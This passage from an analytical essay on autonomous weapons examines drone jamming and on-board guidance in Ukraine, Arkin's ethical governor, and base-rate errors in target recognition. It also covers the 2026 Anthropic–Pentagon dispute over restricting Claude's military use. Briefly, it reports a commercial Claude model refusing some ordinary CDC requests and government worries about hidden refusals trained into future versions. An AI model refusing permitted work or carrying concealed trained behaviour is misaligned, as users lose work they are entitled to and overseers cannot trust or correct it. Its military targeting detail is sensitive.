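An army could run every new version through a fixed set of tests and have lawyers approve a range of acceptable results in advance. This would make weekly updates manageable, but it would catch only the mistakes the test designers had thought to test for. It would not work for a weapon that keeps learning after launch.

### When a government judges itself

The main criticism of national rules is that the same government writes them, applies them and can rewrite them. Human Rights Watch (2023) called on the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has taken an active part in drone strikes. Later that year a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. Outsiders therefore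 cannot tell how many weapons officials have rejected, or what they have accepted as "appropriate" judgement.

Events in 2026 support the point that national rules can be rewritten. Trump's June memorandum rescinded an earlier president's memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, and reopened the directive without needing a vote in Congress. In January, according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon had moved to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

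Defenders of national rules can reply that treaties also depend on governments to interpret and obey them, and that governments can withdraw. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. A national rule is backed by a chain of command that can discipline officers who ignore it and by officials who can refuse to approve a weapon, whereas the mine ban has no comparable authority over a member's army.

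Leaving a treaty is harder than changing a national policy, though a treaty does not guarantee that a state will stay bound by it. A state withdrawing from the mine ban must give six months' public notice and explain its reasons, and it cannot complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict. The White House allowed 90 days for a new directive, and no foreign government had a say in it.

Legislation would narrow that difference within the United States. A pending Senate bill defines the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan as the version in effect on 1 January 2025, so later edits by the department would not change what the statute refers to. But Congress can regulate only American forces, and standards already vary among allies. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, contrasts the American test of appropriate judgement with British doctrine, which uses the phrase "meaningful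 human control". Standards could differ much more between rivals, and a civilian's protection would depend on which army had launched the drone.

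## The case that armed forces need autonomy and that it can spare lives

Treaty supporters and defenders of national rules argue mainly about how to limit autonomous weapons, while advocates of military autonomy worry more about what happens to an army without them. Ukrainian officials and drone makers say that enemy jamming defeats too many remotely piloted drones and that the army has too few people to fly them. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the humanitarian argument that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

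### How jamming led to on-board guidance

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers while wearing video goggles. The pilot sends commands on one radio channel and receives video on another. To stop the drone, soldiers find the pilot's frequency and broadcast a stronger signal on it, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025). The drone then crashes, or flies home if it is built to.

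In 2023 most FPV drones used a few standard frequencies, which made them easy to jam. Manufacturers responded by moving from two main bands to a range of roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Drones also gained digital links that hop between frequencies. Jammers could adapt to each of these changes, so manufacturers also looked for ways to do without the radio link, including on-board guidance for the final approach to the target.

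Published figures rarely separate jamming from other causes of failure. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reported that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Ukrainian official said in July 2024 that most units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, and named jamming as the main problem. The Ukrainian 7th Air Assault Corps claimed in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that its own jammers stopped up to 95% of enemy drones, but it announced this figure on a day honouring jamming specialists. Jamming probably stopped a large share of radio-controlled drones, but these figures do not show exactly how large.

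Terminal guidance works because many jammers have a short range. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, portable Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, while recognition software can lock on to a target from about a kilometre away. The pilot can therefore mark the target before the drone enters the jammed zone. One widely used system has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses any jammed areas on the way to the target.

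CSIS reports that such guidance raised success rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These figures draw on interviews with officers and with manufacturers, who had products to sell. Adoption was slow at first. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. By August 2026 an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment was describing growing use of drones that can finish a mission after losing their link, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

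### Why guidance may not be enough

All of this supports lock-on drones, for which a pilot still selects the target. The argument for letting software select the target applies when a pilot loses the radio signal before seeing one. Some jammers cover much larger areas, and hills or the curve of the Earth can also block the signal. In a separate paper, CSIS warns that most uncrewed systems become "scrap" when they lose their operators. A drone that could search for its own target would still be useful without a signal.

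Pilots are also scarce. Flying an FPV drone takes precise manual control, often with a signal delay of two or three seconds. Forces News reports that Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian drone operators. Ukraine's monthly drone use rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to an average of more than 200,000 in 2025, according to Molloy. On-board guidance has cut training to between 30 minutes and a day, but somebody still has to find a target for each drone. If software did that, one soldier could launch many drones at once.

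The remaining military argument for autonomy is speed. A drone that attacks as soon as it recognises a vehicle does not have to wait for a pilot to decide and send a command. An army that relies on pilots could therefore miss targets that an enemy with autonomous drones would hit. Ukrainians have reason to worry about this because Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Russia has already used such a weapon. If Russian drones no longer need a link to a pilot, Ukraine's jammers will also become less useful.

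Fibre-optic drones are the best evidence that jamming alone does not make autonomy necessary. These drones trail a thin cable that carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot can keep control until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that their share of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard has risen from about a fifth to 70%. But the spool is heavy, and the cable can snag on trees. The typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, although Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50. Each drone still needs a pilot, so the cable does not solve the shortage of pilots or remove the delay while the pilot decides.

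### Ukraine's official justification

Ukrainian officials justify autonomy mainly as a way to save their own soldiers. Russia has far more people to draw on, and CSIS calls removing soldiers from direct combat an "existential necessity" for Ukraine. In 2025 it found that commanders and industry officials broadly agreed on this aim, but it found no written strategy. The commanders and officials wanted as much autonomy as possible in finding and tracking targets, with people still deciding whether to attack.

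Saving soldiers does not always require autonomous weapons. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people operated remotely. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, now wants robots to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). That goal does not specify whether people or machines would select the targets.

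UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the current rules of Ukraine's defence ministry prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets. But it also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, and it quotes a drone engineer who described a deadly attack by such weapons two years earlier. Some manufacturers openly want to go further than the rules allow. ZIR System told CSIS that it was working towards drones that fly, find targets and attack them independently.

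### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Arkin first set out the humanitarian argument at length in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching person is armed may shoot in self-defence, whereas a machine can wait because no soldier dies if it is destroyed. It also has no anger or desire for revenge, and in time it might have better sensors and combine information faster than a person can.

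People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin says this probably contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A machine need not make that mistake, and one working alongside soldiers could also report their violations.

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Only 40% of marines and 55% of soldiers said they would report a comrade for hurting or killing an innocent civilian.

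The survey supports the claim that anger and loyalty to comrades can lead to abuse, but it does not measure how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. Many unlawful killings also result from orders. Arkin lists genocide and strategic advantage among the reasons people kill civilians and observes that such thinking is alien to AI, but the commanders who would use AI can think this way. A machine without fear or anger would also lack the reluctance that leads some soldiers to refuse an unlawful order.

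### How the ethical governor would work

Arkin's answer is to build the refusal into the weapon. The "ethical governor" is software that stands between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Recognition software gives each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty score, λ. People set a minimum score, τ, before the mission. If λ is below τ, the weapon may move to get a better view but may not fire.
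2. The governor compares the situation with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war, and changing them requires permission from two people. Others apply only to the mission, such as its boundaries. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. The governor checks that a rule or order actually requires the attack. Without one, the weapon holds its fire.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would hit the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. The harm it may accept depends on the target's military importance. In a prototype with a scale of 1 to 5, a target at level 1 justified no collateral damage, while one at level 5 could justify a high level.
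5. If any check fails, the governor blocks the attack and tells the operator why.

In one simulation, an aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, although people in the taxi might die. The rules permitted limited collateral damage for that target.

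To make such decisions, the governor needs data on who is a combatant, who has surrendered, where the protected buildings are, how many civilians are nearby and how far each weapon's blast will reach. People must also rate the target's military importance from 1 to 5. That rating therefore contains much of the legal judgement about proportionality, and the software only applies it.

### What the governor cannot check

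In the simulations, the aircraft had already identified the enemy with confidence, which is often the hardest part on a real battlefield. If recognition software labels a tractor as a tank with 99% certainty, the governor will treat it as a tank in every later check. Raising τ helps only if higher scores mean fewer mistakes, and a model can give wrong labels high scores in conditions that were missing from its training data. The governor also has a rule that protects soldiers who surrender, but other software must first recognise the surrender. Arkin lists telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remain.

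A defender of the governor can reply that some prohibitions do not depend on identifying the target. If the map is right and the drone's position is accurate, the governor can keep the drone inside an agreed area, away from a hospital and within a time limit. This would be useful for enforcing limits that a commander has chosen, including several that the ICRC wants, but it is much less than a machine judging for itself whether an attack is lawful.

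The military and humanitarian arguments also conflict. Arkin's design relies on outside intelligence sent over a network, but an army most needs autonomy when jamming has cut that network off. The drone may then have little more than a camera and a small computer. Arkin's design also requires the weapon to hold fire in uncertain cases, which lets many real targets escape. An outnumbered army has a strong reason to lower τ so that fewer escape.

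Arkin has acknowledged that it is too early to know whether the project will succeed and supported a "quasi-moratorium" of at least ten years on developing some classes of these weapons. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use the governor.

Even a working governor would not prove that autonomy spares civilians. Proof would require error rates for soldiers and machines in similar situations, and armies publish neither. The success rates from Ukraine mostly show whether drones reached their targets, not whether the targets were lawful. The number of attacks matters too. If autonomy halved the share of strikes that were mistaken but let an army launch three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by half.

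Advocates can fairly answer that the missing data are no reason to prefer human pilots, who also kill civilians, though the lack of data is no reason to prefer machines either. An army could collect some of the evidence by running targeting software in the background, without letting it fire, and comparing its choices of target with the pilots' choices.

### Who bears the cost of restraint?

The argument from necessity has a broader weakness, because a desperate government could use it to defend almost any weapon, including poison gas. The five states that left the landmine ban used similar reasoning. Humanitarian law already allows for military needs, but an army may not target civilians even if it is losing. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". That is probably true,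 but it does not show which means are justified.

One side's autonomous weapons can also increase the other's need for them. Russia and Ukraine can each point to the other's autonomous drones as a reason to build their own. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will completely remove humans from targeting decisions. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) argues that it is already impossible to stop the development.

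The best reply is that the harm from restraint falls on the country under invasion. If Ukraine keeps a person in every decision to attack and Russia does not, Ukraine may lose soldiers and territory, while distant governments that urge caution lose nothing. This is a serious objection to a rule that only Ukraine follows, but a weaker one to a treaty that binds both sides, provided that Russia would comply.

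Mistakes harm Ukraine too. Many of the places where its drones might search for Russian forces are occupied Ukrainian towns, where most civilians are its own citizens. The case for autonomy is therefore much stronger on empty ground near the front than in those towns.

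## The case that AI is not yet reliable enough, and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

People who take the fourth position accept much of the military case for autonomy but think today's AI is not yet reliable enough. They need not object in principle to a machine selecting a human target. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on 26 February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make AI reliable enough for them.

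American forces already used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, so the company could back its argument by restricting that use. Its refusal to let them use Claude for autonomous weapons led the Pentagon to blacklist the company in March 2026. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the blacklisting was legal.

### What counts as unreliable

Claude is a large language model, software that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write answers or, if connected to other tools, to take actions. Attack drones carry a different kind of program, a small image-recognition model. In a weapon system, a language model would more plausibly read reports from many sensors, decide which objects to attack and assign a drone to each.

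A language model's errors are hard to predict. A radar's maker can usually state the range and weather conditions at which it stops working, but a language model may handle a hundred situations correctly and fail in one that looks no harder. An average error rate does not show this problem. Suppose a system picks the wrong target once in every 100 attacks. If the errors are random, an army that launches 1,000 attacks should expect about ten mistakes, scattered along the front. If they have a common cause, such as snow on farm machinery, all ten may hit the same village on the same morning, because every copy of the model makes the same mistake. Human pilots also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make identical ones at the same time.

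War also produces many situations that a model's training data doesn't cover, because enemies disguise their vehicles and civilians flee in whatever they can find.

Testing can reduce the uncertainty, but there is no generally accepted test for deciding that a model is fit to select targets. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that it errs less than once in 1,000 attacks, they would need about 3,000 trials without an error. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials, and a retrained model would have to be tested again.

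### The argument against generative AI in weapon control

M. L. Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, has argued that governments should prohibit generative AI in any form of weapon control. Generative AI, which includes language models, produces new text, images or plans. Its output is likely given its training, but not guaranteed to be true. A model may therefore report a tank that no sensor detected, in the same fluent prose as a correct report. Unlike a mistake in office work, a missile strike based on such a report can't be corrected later.

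Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person notices the machine's mistakes, and fluent explanations make people more inclined to trust a machine. Cummings's proposed ban is therefore broader than Anthropic's restriction, which allowed Claude to assist people who made the decisions themselves.

A ban on every form of control may be too broad. A model that turns an operator's spoken order into a flight path is less dangerous than one that chooses whom to kill, especially if simpler software checks the route against a map. This kind of check works less well for target selection, because the checking software would have to identify the target correctly itself.

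The "not yet" argument also depends on a technology that is improving quickly. Language models' failure rates on many tasks have fallen with each generation. Amodei's February statement set no error rate at which Anthropic would change its mind, so the company could keep refusing however good the models became, or give in to commercial pressure and call them ready. Still, whoever wants to hand lethal decisions to a model should have to show that it is reliable enough, and there is very little evidence of how language models perform in combat.

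### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

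The two exclusions were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military typed into the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

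Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sensitive government systems free of products that are vulnerable to sabotage or spying. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was indispensable to it.

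Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March.

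### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues on principle that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations its armed forces carry out. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's board. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, made a more measured case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses.

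This argument is strongest against a supplier that decides case by case what to allow. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. If so, a commander facing a sudden drone attack might have needed a company's permission to respond. The argument is weaker against a fixed restriction that both sides know before signing, because the government can refuse the contract and buy from someone else.

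Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about the weapons themselves than the rhetoric implied. A Pentagon spokesman said in February, according to the radio station WFMD, that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But the department's Directive 3000.09 allows human involvement to end when a drone is launched.

The Pentagon worried that a restricted model might stop working in the middle of an operation. It had some reason to think about refusals, because in 2025 a commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic then worked with the government to fix. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*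 (2026), press reports linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no rebuttal. Government lawyers then argued instead that the company might train hidden refusals into a future version, which is at least technically possible. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but Justice Department lawyers said models were too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like ordinary hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

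The opacity argument also supports Anthropic's position on weapons. If testers might miss a refusal that a supplier has hidden, they might also miss conditions in which the model would choose the wrong target. A government that relies on this argument in court will find it harder to claim that the same model is ready to select targets alone.

### Two rulings on two laws

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

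| | Judge Lin, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product and so "deny" its function |
| Does Anthropic qualify? | No, because openly refusing contract terms is not covert sabotage | Yes, whatever its motives |
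| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice before the designation | Required, since the government had shown no urgency | Not required, given the need to act quickly |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws, and the majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon could not avoid the risk by keeping an old version, because it needed systems that improve. Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, quoted in Reuters'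 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" in the 2018 law should mean something deceptive, because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about supply-chain security. Almost every AI developer shapes its model's behaviour through training, so the majority's reading would let the Pentagon treat a very wide range of suppliers as risks.

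The courts disagreed more directly about the Pentagon's motive. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. The timing gives that view some support, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was designated only after it refused. Lin disagreed, relying on what officials wrote at the time. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed its conduct in the press among the reasons for the higher risk. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which makes it hard to believe that he expected the company to sabotage American forces.

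Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. The designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

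Neither court decided whether Claude or any other model is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, or whether the government could force a company to supply an unrestricted model. Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act by the time it announced the ban.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after the government punished Anthropic. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, except to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That exception is narrower than Anthropic's, because it does not obviously forbid a weapon from selecting its own targets if the policy permits this.

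OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later, looser policy would not change its terms. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, behind its own safety filters. A drone that has lost its radio link could not use such a model, although the model could have helped to choose the drone's targets before launch. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken the business his company lost, but his doubt about the filters is reasonable, since a request to rank a list of vehicles may not show whether a person will check the result.

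Google's agreement for classified work reportedly allows any lawful government purpose. It states that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI also reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

| Company | Position on autonomous weapons | Who decides what is allowed |
|---|---|---|
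| Anthropic | Prohibited lethal autonomous warfare | The contract, whatever the law permits |
| OpenAI | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | Mostly existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Google | Reportedly discouraged without appropriate oversight | Reportedly the government |
| xAI | No separate exclusion reported | The government, within the law |

Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

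### Can a supplier's restrictions govern weapons?

A supplier can withhold only its own product. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI's deal confirmed this within hours. An army can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on its own computers. Many attack drones need no language model. If Anthropic's exclusion had survived, it would have kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could still have acquired such weapons.

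A company's restrictions have more force when its product is hard to replace. In April, during the lawsuits, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. A leading company has some bargaining power, but only until a competitor catches up. It must also be willing to accept lost revenue if it refuses to lift its restrictions. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

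A buyer that signs a contract may still break it. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or from the Pentagon. A model that refused forbidden tasks would be harder to misuse, but the Pentagon says it fears such built-in refusals.

Suppliers can still provide useful evidence, because they know more than most buyers about how their models fail. If a company explains why its model is unfit to select targets, military testers can look for the same faults in a competitor's. Contract terms can also serve as a stopgap while legislators decide on a rule for every supplier. The appeals court's ruling makes both harder. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

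## Do drones that choose their own targets hit the right ones?

Armies do not publish error rates for target selection, and the success rates from Ukraine are for drones whose pilots had already chosen the target. A few reports describe drones in Libya and Ukraine that may have searched for targets themselves, but none gives a count of right and wrong choices. Such a count would depend as much on how many civilians are nearby as on how good the recognition software is.

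### How recognition software labels a vehicle

Engineers train an attack drone's recognition model on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled it "tank", "lorry" and so on. A training program runs each picture through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the shapes and textures that usually go with a tank produce a high score for "tank". In flight, the model processes each frame of the camera's video and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1.

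According to CSIS, ZIR System's software can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery and tanks, among other types. These labels do not identify an enemy. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a tank that the drone recognises may belong to its own side. A lorry may be carrying shells or flour. Someone has to decide which types the drone may attack and where, and the software then treats every match as a target.

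Distance and weather also affect accuracy. A vehicle a kilometre away may fill only a small part of the image. CSIS reports that the recognition range can reach two kilometres in the best conditions, but that fog, rain, snow and darkness can make cameras much less effective. Ukrainian developers prefer several small models, each trained on a particular kind of footage, to one large model. They have found the small ones more accurate, and such models can run on cheap onboard computers. But a model fitted closely to one kind of footage may do worse on another.

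Somebody also has to set a confidence threshold, which works like the minimum score τ in Arkin's ethical governor. Suppose a half-hidden tank scores 0.6 and a tractor with a long boom scores 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, the drone spares the tractor but misses the tank, and with a threshold of 0.5 it attacks both. No threshold gets both right, because the tractor looks more like the tanks in the training pictures than the real tank does. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other, but better training data can reduce the overlap between the scores of real targets and other objects.

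The model's match scores are easy to misread as probabilities. A score of 0.9 only means that nine in ten such matches are correct if engineers have checked the scores against what the objects actually were, in conditions like those where the drone will fly.

### Why most of a good model's matches can be wrong

Suppose a drone searches an area that contains 2 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones. Its software detects 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones. On average, it will flag 1.9 military vehicles (2 × 0.95) and 5 civilian ones (100 × 0.05), so about 28% of the flagged vehicles (1.9 of 6.9) will be military. If the drone came across the vehicles in random order and attacked the first one it flagged, it would hit a civilian vehicle about seven times in ten.

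The software correctly classifies 95% of military vehicles and 95% of civilian ones, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. But there are fifty times as many civilian vehicles, so the 5% it mistakes for military ones outnumber the military vehicles it correctly identifies. The table shows how the results change if the army adjusts the threshold or sends the drone somewhere else. All the figures are invented.

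| | Military / civilian vehicles | Military vehicles detected | Civilian vehicles misclassified | Correct / false matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 / 100 | 95% | 5% | 1.9 / 5 | 28% |
| Higher threshold | 2 / 100 | 80% | 1% | 1.6 / 1 | 62% |
| Lower threshold | 2 / 100 | 99% | 15% | 2.0 / 15 | 12% |
| Original threshold, military convoy route | 50 / 5 | 95% | 5% | 47.5 / 0.25 | 99% |

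With the higher threshold, most matches are correct, but the software misses one military vehicle in five. To make 95% of matches correct in the original area without missing more military vehicles, engineers would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles that the software misclassifies from 5% to 0.1%. On the convoy route, more than 95% of the original software's matches are already correct. A commander can therefore improve accuracy more by choosing where and when the drone searches than a programmer can by adjusting the threshold. This is a practical argument for the ICRC's proposed limits on area and situation, separate from its legal argument.

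Real errors would also cluster. For example, the software might flag most of the pickups in a village where soldiers also drive pickups. Pilots face the same imbalance between military and civilian vehicles, but a pilot who is unsure can follow a vehicle for ten minutes and see who gets out. Software could in principle use the same clues, but a model that classifies single frames does not.

Some analysts think large numbers of drones make accuracy less important. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons, argues that the quantity of such weapons would completely cancel out even a hypothetical 25% error rate in their software. This holds for missed targets, because an attacker who sends four drones at every tank will probably destroy the tank even if some of them fail. It does not hold for false matches, because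 four times as many drones will also hit about four times as many of the wrong vehicles. An attacker who does not care about hitting the wrong vehicles has little reason to raise the confidence threshold for a strike.

### Hit rates when a pilot has chosen the target

A lock-on drone avoids most of the problem of identifying the right target because its software only has to find the same object again in the next frame. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, such drones still relied on people to tell targets apart in June 2025.

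The best-known hit rates come from the CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar. Front-line drone operators told Bondar that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed on only 10% to 15% of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30% to 50%. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the much-quoted rise to 70–80% with on-board guidance. Their agreement is some evidence for the figure, but they may all have been repeating the same estimate, and the study does not give the number of flights behind it.

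The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. CSIS says guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is about right for a pilot whose hit rate rises from 20% to between 70% and 80%. Reaching the same rate would be a seven- or eightfold improvement for a pilot who hits 10% of the time, but at most a 1.6-fold improvement for a skilled pilot who already hits half of all targets. Guidance probably helps an army most by making its novice pilots effective.

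CSIS also uses a loose definition of a hit. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point. That may be good enough on open ground, but on a street a few metres can separate an armoured vehicle from someone's home. The figures do not show what happened in the 20% to 30% of missions that failed. A drone that falls into a field and one that switches from its target to a passing car would both count as failures.

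The most important limitation for autonomous weapons is that these hit rates don't measure whether the pilot chose the right target. A drone could have an excellent hit rate and still attack mostly civilians. Suppose 100 drones like the one in the earlier example each chose one of their matches and attacked it. With an 80% hit rate, about 80 would hit something, but only about 22 would hit a military vehicle. Ukraine's 80% figure measures steering, so it isn't evidence that autonomous weapons choose the right targets.

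### Libya and the test near Chasiv Yar

The first widely publicised case of a weapon that may have chosen its own targets came from Libya. In 2021 the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo there reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish loitering munition, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel said the weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator.

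The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but it did not identify a particular attack in which one selected the target, or anyone killed in such an attack. Many news reports nevertheless took its account to mean that a machine had chosen and killed a person. The panel's job was to trace weapons that had reached Libya despite the embargo, and wreckage can prove that a weapon was there without showing which mode it was in. The manufacturer's chief executive later said the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though a company accused of supplying the first killer robot has reason to deny it. The case is reasonable evidence that somebody in Libya used a weapon that could attack without an operator, but weak evidence that the weapon attacked that way.

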